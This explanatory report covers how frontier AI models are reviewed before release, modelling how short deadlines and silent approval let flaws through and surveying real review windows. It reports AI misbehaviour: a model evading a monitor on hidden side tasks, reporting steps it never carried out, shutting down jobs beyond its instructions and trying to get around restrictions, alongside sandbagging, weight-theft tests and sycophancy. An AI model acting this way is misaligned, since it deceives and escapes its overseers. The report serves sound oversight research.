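# Deadlines and silent approval in the pre-release review of frontier AI safety evaluations

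## What is checked before a frontier AI model is released, and who checks it?

Before an AI company releases a new flagship model, people inside and outside the company test it for dangerous abilities and behaviour. They also check the documents in which the company reports those tests and explains why it thinks the model is safe enough to release. This process, called pre-release review, has no settled form. Reviewers usually work towards a launch or publication date, and a company or a law may also set what happens if a reviewer does not answer in time, for example by treating silence as approval. Deadlines and silent approval both save time, but both could plausibly let a serious flaw through, for different reasons.

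A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets new AI laws, also uses legal definitions. It covers models that fall under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and "general-purpose models with systemic risk" under the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI's definition of the severe harms at issue includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

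A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do, or tends to do, things that could cause serious harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describes the main kinds in its 2024 account *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. In automated tests, the model answers questions about a dangerous subject, and a second model grades the answers against an expert's rubric. Agent tests give the model tools and a longer task, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model or get around its safeguards. Uplift studies compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search.

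UK AISI estimated that automated tests take a few days, while full red teaming and uplift studies can take several weeks. It therefore planned to start with the lighter tests and run the heavier ones only where the first results were worrying. A tight schedule thus affects which kinds of evidence reviewers have, as well as how carefully they can read it.

Developers report the results in two kinds of document. A system card, published with each model, reports the model's safety evaluations and the decision to release it. A risk report is a developer's periodic written argument about how dangerous its models are, given their capabilities and safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company's cards and risk reports use the same tests, but each risk report covers all of its models at once and follows a separate schedule. The Opus 5 card runs to more than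 190 pages.

### The model and the text about it

Some reviewers examine the model and ask whether it is safe enough to release. Others check whether the safety report on it is correct and complete. Either group can find problems when the other finds none. For example, an accurate report can describe a model that is not safe enough to release.

The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows the difference. OpenAI released the card and the model on 3 September 2026. Six days later it revised the section on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends), adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. It also removed a chart to reduce confusion. On 22 September it corrected Astra's figures on a health benchmark because the earlier runs had been misconfigured. These entries record post-launch changes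 to what OpenAI had said about the model, not to the model itself.

Outside assessors sometimes review a developer's safety tests rather than run their own. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes such a review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI had deliberately retrained a copy of the model to be dangerous, to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do with it. Few outside the big laboratories have the infrastructure to repeat that work, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the final procedure in response to their comments, and published its reasons where it declined a recommendation. The assessors needed the underlying evidence and enough time to think about it, and access to the model alone would not have been much use.

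### From checkpoint to launch

As they train a model, developers save versions of it, called checkpoints or snapshots. Anthropic tests several of these during training, including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which gives a better view of the model's underlying capabilities. It bases its final judgment on the release candidate and the trend across earlier snapshots. Anthropic ran most of the Opus 5 evaluations in-house.

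Outside testing can start before a model is final. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a non-profit's questionnaire to AI companies, OpenAI reported that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. No schedule can entirely remove the trade-off between testing an early checkpoint, which leaves more time but is not quite the model the public will get, and waiting for the final candidate.

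Staff then interpret the results, write them up and comment on each other's drafts, and much of this work involves making and assessing arguments. For example, Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Opus 5 had done about as well on the automated tests as Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, and slightly better on some of them, but Anthropic relied on additional evidence that Mythos 5 was still stronger in this field. A colleague who reviews that conclusion must weigh the additional evidence, which takes longer than comparing a score with a threshold.

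The last step is deciding whether to release the model. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reads the written reports, including one devoted to the safeguards, and judges how much risk remains. It then advises OpenAI's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. If the remaining risk is above the acceptable level, OpenAI's stated rule is not to deploy the model without further safeguards.

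Anthropic publishes a system card alongside each release, so the card is due on the launch date, and any slack in the launch schedule gives people more time to write and check it. Indirect evidence suggests that developers often have a date in mind before the findings are in. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists possible interference with release schedules among the drawbacks of longer outside evaluations, which can only be a drawback if a schedule exists while the evaluators are still working. UK AISI called rigorous testing to tight timelines before deployment "a key challenge". If the launch date doesn't move, the final tests, the outside assessors' write-up, the drafting and the internal comment must all fit between the last checkpoint and the launch, and a delay in training shortens that time.

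Developers can delay their plans. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one type while it strengthened safeguards and prepared a new version of its safety policy, as eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). But that pause followed an incident in which an unreleased model had reached outside systems during testing, so it is weak evidence that a reviewer who had not finished reading could also get a developer to pause.

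### Who reviews, what they see and what they can stop

The developer's own safety staff have the most access, including to every version of the model, the training data and the people who built it, but their formal role is often only advisory. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject them. Some internal checks are binding. For Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it internally, though internal use and public release are approved separately.

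A company's board sees far less of the raw evidence than its staff, but it may have the power to stop a launch. OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025) states that the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the company's directors, must approve a risk report when the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Marginal risk is roughly the argument that a model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already create. Since April 2026 the Trust can also request an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. These Anthropic rules are part of what the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls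 a "voluntary framework".

An external evaluator is a private or governmental body outside the developer that tests a model or reviews a safety report. Private evaluators include METR, known for measuring how long a task AI agents can complete on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions. Their access varies by engagement. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where the evaluator can only query the model and read its output, from grey-box access, which adds a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access, which is full access, including the ability to retrain the model. They found that evaluators often get only black-box access and little technical information. OpenAI has in some cases given assessors more access, including to versions with fewer safeguards or to the model's written reasoning,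 which may help an evaluator detect that the model is underperforming on purpose.

At least one company has recently given outside assessors more access. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements that give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire "deep access" inside the company. Depending on the task, this can include checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with engineers, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will study alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. This is far more access than a few days of questioning a finished model, but it does not give the firms a veto. The big developers can limit these firms' access and do without their evaluations, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety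 Are Reporting* (2026). OpenAI also pays its assessors or subsidises their costs, unless they decline, and states that no payment depends on the result.

Government institutes know about national security threats, which private firms usually don't, but otherwise their position is not much stronger. UK AISI tested Opus 5 for both cyberattack skills and alignment before its release in July 2026. Two months later, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press found that it had no permanent head, no longer published its research, and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth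 of UK AISI's. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for outside tests to certify a system as safe, so a company's report that an institute tested its model does not mean that the institute passed it.

### Deadlines and defaults

The review window is the time between a reviewer's first access to a model or text and the deadline for comments. For outside evaluators of frontier models, it often lasts only days. Its length determines how much a reviewer can examine. What happens if the reviewer has not responded by the deadline depends on the default.

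Explicit approval means that nothing goes ahead until the reviewer says yes, while silent approval counts a reviewer who does not object by the deadline as having approved. Suppose a specialist receives a system card on Monday, with comments due on Friday, and is ill all week. Under explicit approval, the card waits or someone finds another specialist. Under silent approval, the card goes out on Friday, and the record lists the specialist as having approved a card they never read.

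A review can also have no deadline. OpenAI's contracts with outside assessors require them to submit their reports for "review and approval in writing prior to any publication", and the published clause sets no deadline for OpenAI's answer. Because publication requires explicit approval, assessors could wait indefinitely. The remaining combination is a draft that circulates with no due date, on the understanding that work continues unless somebody objects. If nobody sets a date, that review will end when the model launches.

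Short review windows at AI companies are well documented, but they are not evidence that a developer treats a reviewer's silence as approval. No such provision has yet turned up in any frontier developer's published rules. Silent approval also differs from a review in which the reviewer has no vote. If Apollo Research runs out of time on a model, the developer may launch anyway, but Apollo is not recorded as having approved the launch.

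Deadlines and silent approval can each lead to a false approval, in which a model or report is passed despite a serious flaw. The term is broader than "false negative" in the testing literature, which Charnock and colleagues use for a dangerous capability that evaluators fail to detect. A false approval can happen because testers miss the danger, or because they record it deep in a long report and the person whose approval counts never reads that far.

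## How do a short deadline and silent approval let a flaw through?

Simple arithmetic separates the effect of a short deadline from that of silent approval and shows when each makes the other worse. The inputs are invented, so the results are only an illustration.

### One reviewer

Suppose a safety report contains a serious flaw, and one reviewer has *t* working days to comment on it. Three probabilities matter:

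- *a*, the chance that the reviewer examines the report at all;
- *d*, the chance that a reviewer who examines it finds the flaw in time;
- *s*, the chance that a reviewer who has not examined it signs anyway.

Assume for now that a reviewer who finds the flaw always objects, and that the objection stops the report.

Under silent approval, the reviewer stops the report only by examining it and finding the flaw, which happens with probability *a*·*d*. The chance of a false approval is therefore

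1 − *a*·*d*.

Under explicit approval, the flaw can get through in two ways. The reviewer may examine the report and miss the flaw, with probability *a*(1 − *d*), or may sign without reading, with probability (1 − *a*)*s*. The chance of a false approval is

*a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*s*.

Subtracting the second formula from the first leaves (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*), the chance that the reviewer neither reads the report nor signs. The default therefore matters only for reviewers who don't read it. If everyone reads the report, both rules let the same flaws through. The same is true if everyone who hasn't read it signs anyway (*s* = 1), except that explicit approval requires an extra email.

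To bring in the deadline, suppose that each day of work gives the reviewer the same chance of finding a flaw that is still hidden. Then

*d* = 1 − exp(−*t*/τ),

where τ is the average number of days the reviewer would need to find the flaw. With τ = 10, a reviewer who examines the report finds the flaw 26% of the time in 3 days and 86% of the time in 20. The early days are worth the most. Going from 3 days to 6 adds 19 percentage points, while going from 17 to 20 adds about 5.

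If the reviewer examines 60% of reports (*a* = 0.6) and never signs one unread (*s* = 0), the flaw gets through under silent approval 84% of the time with a 3-day window and 48% with a 20-day window. Under explicit approval, those figures fall to 44% and 8%.

With these inputs, requiring explicit approval within 3 days works about as well as keeping silent approval and allowing 20 days. But explicit approval also stalls 40% of reports, including sound ones, because the reviewer has neither read nor signed them. Somebody must then remind the reviewer or find another. Reminders help if they lead the reviewer to read the report. If the reviewer signs just to stop the reminders, *s* goes up and the advantage of explicit approval shrinks.

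### Why more time should find more flaws

The main reason to expect *d* to rise with time is that people who decide faster make more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) traces the first demonstration of this for choices to a 1911 experiment, in which people judged which of two slightly different lines was longer and their accuracy varied with the time they took. Still, *d* need not rise with time, since a reviewer might spot a flaw on the first morning or never.

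In the dominant explanation, people gather noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, and then they answer. A high threshold gives the noise time to average out. Haste lowers the threshold, so people answer sooner and more of their answers are due to chance. Heitz compares this to checking a factory batch for defects, where an inspector samples items one at a time until there is enough evidence to accept or reject the batch. Similarly, a reviewer checking the tables in a system card at some point concludes that the card is probably fine, and a close deadline makes this happen sooner. People also settle for less confidence as a deadline approaches, according to an experiment by Thura and colleagues cited in *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice*.

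Experts also lower their thresholds under time pressure. In *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts*, Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues (2018) asked 37 students and 19 pathologists to sort images of white blood cells into normal and leukaemia-associated cells. Participants had 5 seconds per image in one condition and 1 second in another. Both groups were less cautious in the 1-second condition. The pathologists were also slightly worse at telling the cells apart, but that difference was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence that haste makes experts less cautious than that it makes them less accurate.

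An older theory held that people mix careful answers with pure guesses, and that haste only makes them guess more often. If so, haste would lower *a* and leave *d* unchanged. Heitz describes an experiment that prevented quick guesses by letting people answer only on a signal. Their accuracy still depended on the time they had, so guessing can't be the whole explanation. In a report review, haste could lead some people to skip the report and others to read it less carefully.

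The shape of the curve also has some support. Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger, in *Two-component model of security inspection*, gave 416 airport screeners 40 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a bomb. They fitted a curve in which the chance of having found the target rises roughly exponentially with search time. The curve fitted well, with an average r² of about 0.8 (a perfect fit would be 1). Trained screeners took 5.7 seconds on average to make a correct detection, against 9.1 for untrained ones, which suggests that τ depends on the reviewer as well as the flaw. The researchers disguised the true detection rates for security reasons, so their results can't confirm the curve's height.

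These tasks take seconds, while reviewing a safety report takes days and involves following an argument. Only the formula's shape comes from these tasks. The formula is also more favorable to reviewers than the curves psychologists usually fit, which have a delayed start and a ceiling.

The delay is the time a reviewer needs before they can do better than guessing. They may need two days, for example, to get access to the files and understand how the developer ran its tests. Under silent approval, a two-day delay raises the chance of a false approval from 84% to 94% with a 3-day window, but only from 48% to 50% with a 20-day window.

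The ceiling reflects flaws that reviewers won't find even with extra time, because they lack the necessary information. A reviewer who sees only the text of a system card would struggle to discover a misconfigured test run, like the one behind GPT-6 Astra's incorrect health figures, whether they had three days or three months.

### How the deadline and the default interact

For a single reviewer, the gap between the two rules does not depend on *d*. In the example, the gap is 40 percentage points with either window. If a short deadline only made people read less carefully, it would raise the number of false approvals by the same amount under both rules, and the default would matter as much as before.

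But a short deadline probably also lowers *a*, the chance that the reviewer looks at the report. A reviewer who is ill for a week can still read it within 20 working days, but not within 3. Suppose the 3-day window halves *a*, from 0.6 to 0.3. Silent approval now passes the flaw 92% of the time and explicit approval 22%, so the gap grows from 40 points to 70. The figure for explicit approval is lower because 70% of reports stall unread, not because the reviewer catches more flaws.

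A company with a launch date is unlikely to tolerate that for long. If pressure leads half of the non-readers to sign, explicit approval lets the flaw through 57% of the time and the gap falls to 35 points. A short deadline can therefore make the default matter more if it reduces the number of people who read, or less if it gets the others to sign without reading.

### Several reviewers

Frontier safety reports usually have more than one reader, which should help. Suppose three readers work independently. Under silent approval, the flaw passes only if none of them objects, so the chance is (1 − *a*·*d*)³. Under explicit approval, assume that all three must sign. Both cases use the original inputs, *a* = 0.6, *s* = 0 and τ = 10.

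| Rule | Flaw passes, 3 days | Flaw passes, 20 days | Sound reports stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent approval, one reviewer | 84% | 48% | 0% |
| Explicit approval, one reviewer | 44% | 8% | 40% |
| Silent approval, three reviewers | 60% | 11% | 0% |
| Explicit approval, three reviewers | 9% | under 0.1% | 78% |

With three reviewers, the default matters more when the deadline is short, even if the default doesn't affect how many of them read the report. The gap between the rules is 51 points at 3 days and 11 points at 20. With 20 days, at least one reviewer will probably read the report and find the flaw, so the others' silence matters less. With 3 days, it is less likely that any of them will find it.

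These figures depend heavily on the reviewers being independent, and they may not be if they know about each other. Each may assume that the other two will read the report closely. If that lowers *a* from 0.6 to about 0.25, three reviewers under silent approval and a 20-day window are no better than one reviewer who expects no help. The company may not notice, because the record can look the same whether a reviewer read every page and found nothing or never opened the file.

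Reviewers can also fail together without relying on each other. They may all be working on the same launch when a crisis takes up their week. Suppose that in 40% of cases none of the three reads the report, and in the other 60% all of them do. Each reviewer is as likely to read it as before, but with silent approval and 20 days the flaw now passes 40% of the time rather than 11%. Adding more reviewers from the same team would barely change that. Explicit approval does help here, because a report that nobody has read gets no signatures.

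### Flaws that every reviewer misses

Careful reviewers who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities to write the same program from a single specification without discussing it, then ran all 27 programs on a million test cases. Each program was very reliable, and 23 of them were right more than 99.9% of the time. But they failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight of the 27 failed at once. Knight and Leveson suspected this was because some parts of a problem are harder than others, and the students gave very similar answers when asked which parts had troubled them most.

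The same could be true of safety reports. If a subtle statistical error is hard for one expert to see, it is probably hard for the next one too. Suppose 20% of serious flaws are invisible to everyone who might review the report. With three otherwise independent reviewers, silent approval and 20 days, the chance of a false approval rises from 11% to 29%, and no number of extra reviewers or days can bring it below 20%. Explicit approval doesn't solve this problem either. It may delay the report until the reviewers have read it, but they will still sign in good faith if they can't see the flaw.

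AI reviewers can read every page and never fall ill, which would bring *a* close to 1, but they also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI models to judge which of two answers was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. On one set of questions, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right 92% of the time on average. But the correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always fail together. By the study's measure, the three judges supplied about as much independent information as 1.4 judges. That measure does not predict how often a majority vote will be right, and choosing between two answers is a much smaller job than reviewing a safety report. Still, three AI approvals should not count as three separate checks.

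Using a competitor's model may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer and when they are more accurate. But among the frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested, pairs from different companies were about as correlated as pairs from the same one. Weaker models made more distinctive mistakes, and adding five of them to a panel of six frontier models raised the panel's independent information from the equivalent of 1.9 judges to 3.8. For a safety report, a reviewer with a different background may therefore be more useful than another strong reviewer of the same type.

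### Findings that arrive and are overruled

In the calculation so far, an objection always stops the report. If the people in charge instead act on only half of the objections they receive, the chance of a false approval with one reviewer and 20 days rises from 48% to 74% under silent approval and from 8% to 34% under explicit approval. The gap between the rules stays at 40 percentage points, as long as nobody can approve the report without the reviewer's signature under explicit approval.

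This happened at OpenAI in 2025, when the company launched an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its other tests and a trial with users looked good. It later withdrew the update and described the launch as "the wrong call". Willison (2025), in the blog entry *2nd May 2025*, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was putting automated tests and user trials ahead of the testers' impressions.

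OpenAI also had no pre-release test for sycophancy at the time, so the testers had only an impression to weigh against favourable numbers. With more time, they might have been able to measure what they had noticed. If the release had required their explicit approval, someone would have had to ask them whether "slightly off" meant they opposed it.

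## How long do reviewers of frontier models get, and what have short windows cost?

UK AISI had three working days to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026, like the 3-day window in the calculation above. The 20-day window matches the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Most recent windows on public record are much closer to three days than to 20.

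### The windows on record

The fullest list of testing times is miclchen's unofficial *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which collects statements from developers' system cards and evaluators' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the original research. miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, and advises readers to check the sources before relying on it. The list's dates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, match those in METR's report, and its entry for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is consistent with the one week reported by Charnock and colleagues.

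No review window lengths have been found for models released from June 2026 onwards. News reports on those models, such as ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* and the later article by Kelly, mostly cover whether a reviewer had access at all.

| Model and release | Reviewer | Window | Working days (approx.) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 | miclchen |
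| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | about a week | 5 | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint | 5 | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 11–15 | miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | three weeks | 15 | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | access 7 days before launch | 5 | miclchen |
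| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | two weeks | 9 | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 6 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US CAISI | one week | 5 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US CAISI | one week | 5 | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio (biological risks) | 8 days | 6 | miclchen |
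| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | no access before release | 0 | ITPro |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | UK AISI | tested before release | not known | ITPro |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, September 2026 | UK AISI | reportedly no access before US testing | not known | Kelly |

METR's windows grew from about a week in early 2025 to three weeks for GPT-5 that August, then fell to two weeks for Codex-Max. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell from eight days for Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6, ten weeks later. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.5 described the outside testing as arranged at "fairly short notice", with a "very rapid turnaround".

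UK AISI's exclusion in September 2026 probably had little to do with launch dates. Anthropic let American organisations test Mythos 5.1, and UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee chair that nobody outside the US had access. For the models released on 22 September, Kelly cited a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to wait until US authorities had finished their own tests.

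The published windows may not be typical. Many models went through outside tests of undisclosed length, and those windows could have been longer or shorter. Evaluators have a reason to mention short windows, because these limit what the results can show, and developers have a reason to mention long ones.

A published window can also overstate how long the evaluator had with the right model. During its two-week review of Codex-Max, METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and a second one on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the second was the final version. The next day it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November, about two days after that warning. Everything in METR's published report dates from after the warning, except results that clearly refer to an early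 checkpoint.

METR still concluded that Codex-Max was a low-risk step beyond GPT-5, and thought that none of the remaining problems would change that conclusion. But it could not complete a like-for-like comparison of the different software through which the model can act, which it attributed to infrastructure. It also checked the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance in only 81 test runs.

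### The 20-day benchmark

Appendix 3.4 of the 2025 EU code describes a period of at least 20 business days, about four weeks, as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". AEF-1, a 2025 standard for the conditions under which outside evaluators should work, describes 20 business days as "often necessary" when evaluators assess "substantially novel systems".

According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with one to three weeks can run existing tests, try basic prompts and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones, build software suited to the model or repeat tests that failed. Longer access makes all of this possible and lets them repeat a test often enough to be confident in the result. This comparison assumes that the evaluator's staff stays the same size, so more days mean more hours of expert work. An evaluator that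 doubled its team for a week might recover some of the lost time, although two people can't always design an experiment in half the time one person needs.

Only one of the recent windows comes close to the benchmark. METR first had access to GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, 20 working days before the launch on 7 August, but it shared preliminary results on 1 August, and it is unclear whether its access lasted until launch day. The other windows of known length in 2025 and 2026 ranged from three to about 15 working days.

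A window shorter than 20 business days isn't necessarily too short. AEF-1's wording concerns novel systems, and many releases are modest updates to a model that the evaluator has already studied. Because METR had already spent three weeks on GPT-5, it could ask the narrower question of whether Codex-Max went much beyond that model. The benchmark also has drawbacks. Charnock and colleagues point out that the developer must assign staff to support a longer evaluation, and that a model may change so much over 20 business days that the public gets something different from what the evaluators tested.

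The benchmark is best understood as a planning estimate. AEF-1 links it to the stages of an evaluation, and neither passage implies that anyone has measured how many more flaws evaluators find in 20 days than in 10.

### Testers' complaints and developers' answers

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to evaluate OpenAI's o3, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved in the testing described it as less thorough and short of resources. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

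The contrast between six months and a few days is probably too stark. METR had at least 15 days with o3. The six months for GPT-4 may describe OpenAI's whole testing programme, since OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before the launch but did not say how long any of them had access. Still, miclchen infers from published dates that some testers of GPT-4o had access for about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024, much longer than any window in the table.

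OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A former technical employee also objected that OpenAI tested checkpoints rather than finished models, and OpenAI replied that the two were nearly identical.

With automation, a week may be enough for an evaluator who has a good set of tests ready to run. But automation can't shorten red teaming and uplift studies as much, because they depend on specialists and human participants. The Financial Times found gaps in this slower kind of work. OpenAI had promised to check for misuse by retraining models on specialised data, which takes custom datasets and outside experts, but had reportedly done so only with older and less capable models. OpenAI replied that no standard required such retraining and that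 it documented its methods openly.

Fifteen months later, in July 2026, testers made similar complaints in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Some said they had far less time with new models than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the developer capped how much they could use it. With these limits, testers may get much less than a week's testing done in a week of access.

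Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thought evaluators get short windows and limited access because they depend on the companies. Developers grant access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". If he is right, evaluators may also hesitate to ask for more time. Axios did not print a response from any developer to the complaint about testing time.

### A test that would have taken too long to build

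The clearest example of a lost assessment involves Opus 4.6. Apollo Research received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. According to miclchen, Apollo says it had less testing time than these dates suggest. Apollo decided that it would need new experiments, but gave no formal assessment because it expected them to take "a significant amount of time". Anthropic reported this in the system card.

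Here the lack of time definitely had an effect, because Apollo gave it as the reason for not offering an opinion. Nobody knows whether that opinion would have been unfavourable, and 20 business days might not have been enough to build the experiments.

Automation would have been of limited use to Apollo, because the slow step was working out what to test. Apollo could presumably have run the tests it already had and reported the scores, but readers might then have taken a weak result as reassurance. Apollo declined instead, and Anthropic published that it had, so readers of the card could see that Apollo's assessment was missing.

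### One day with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has published an unusually frank account of its 24-hour alignment review of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. The company released the model in April 2026 only to selected partners, for use in cyber defence, after its own staff had used it. With earlier models, staff could start using a new version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. This time Anthropic added the review before staff could use the model, because a misaligned model could do damage inside the company's own systems.

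For those 24 hours Anthropic kept the model out of internal tools where it can act on its own, such as Claude Code. A small team of specialists in alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and security ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. An automated auditor tested the model in invented scenarios, and in some runs the team suppressed the model's awareness that it was being tested. The team also replayed a week of real staff requests to coding agents. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. The team then combined its findings into one recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before lifting the block.

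The reviewers found no sign that the model was consistently pursuing harmful goals of its own, and recommended going ahead. The model refused to help steal weights or keys, even under pressure. But the reviewers found that it was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without alerting a monitor, and that it sometimes misrepresented its work, for example by reporting steps it had not carried out. Internal use began on 24 February.

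The most concerning behaviour emerged only after the 24-hour review, and Anthropic acknowledged that the review had not caught it. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all of them with early versions of the model. In one, staff asked the model to end a single evaluation job and it shut down others as well (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026, *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*).

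In a later retrospective, Anthropic gave several reasons. The automated auditor was poor at imitating very long working sessions, where the company expected the most trouble. Many of the worst behaviours were rare, so reviewers needed a large number of sessions to see one. Restricting the model to a small group made the review safer but exposed it to fewer kinds of situation than ordinary use would. The short window itself "encouraged focus on the most blatant failures". Anthropic also thought it should have rehearsed the tests on an earlier version to find technical problems in advance.

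The problem of rare behaviour can be put in numbers. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs in internal use. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction *p* of outputs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* outputs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.01%, testers need about 30,000 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. Anthropic found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002% of outputs, and at that rate testers would need about 1.5 million. Automated tests might produce that many in a day if the outputs were short, but this is much harder when each one comes from a working session that lasts hours. The calculation also assumes that the tests provoke the behaviour as often as real work does.

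This case separates the effect of the deadline from that of the default. Silence did not lift the block, which stayed in place until the research leaders had reviewed a recommendation. The reviewers examined the model but missed the flaw. The failure therefore came from a low *d*, the chance of finding a flaw in time, and explicit approval could not have prevented it.

Anthropic's account is good evidence that a tight deadline can steer reviewers towards obvious problems, because the company drew that conclusion about its own staff. It is weaker evidence that a longer review would have caught the incidents. Only one of the reasons Anthropic gives for missing them is directly about the time allowed, and the same auditor and small group might have missed them even with a week. The 24-hour review was also new, and under the old procedure staff would have had the model a day sooner. Anthropic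 still thinks the review was worth having and plans to repeat it with future models.

A second document about the same model, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), puts the overall risk from the model's misalignment at "very low, but higher than for previous models". In it, Anthropic also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. The company did not think these errors made Mythos Preview significantly dangerous, but it judged that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. According to Verma and Tkeshelashvili, the update also acknowledges that the most worrying behaviour appeared only in monitored internal use, and that long sessions on networked computers were hard to test properly in a short time.

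### More time at the end, or earlier access?

Verma and Tkeshelashvili think testing before deployment is still necessary, but they would put more weight on releasing a model in stages, monitoring it, responding to incidents and periodically renewing its authorisation. On this view, a reviewer's work has no fixed end date, so the length of the window matters less. They don't conclude that Anthropic should simply have taken longer.

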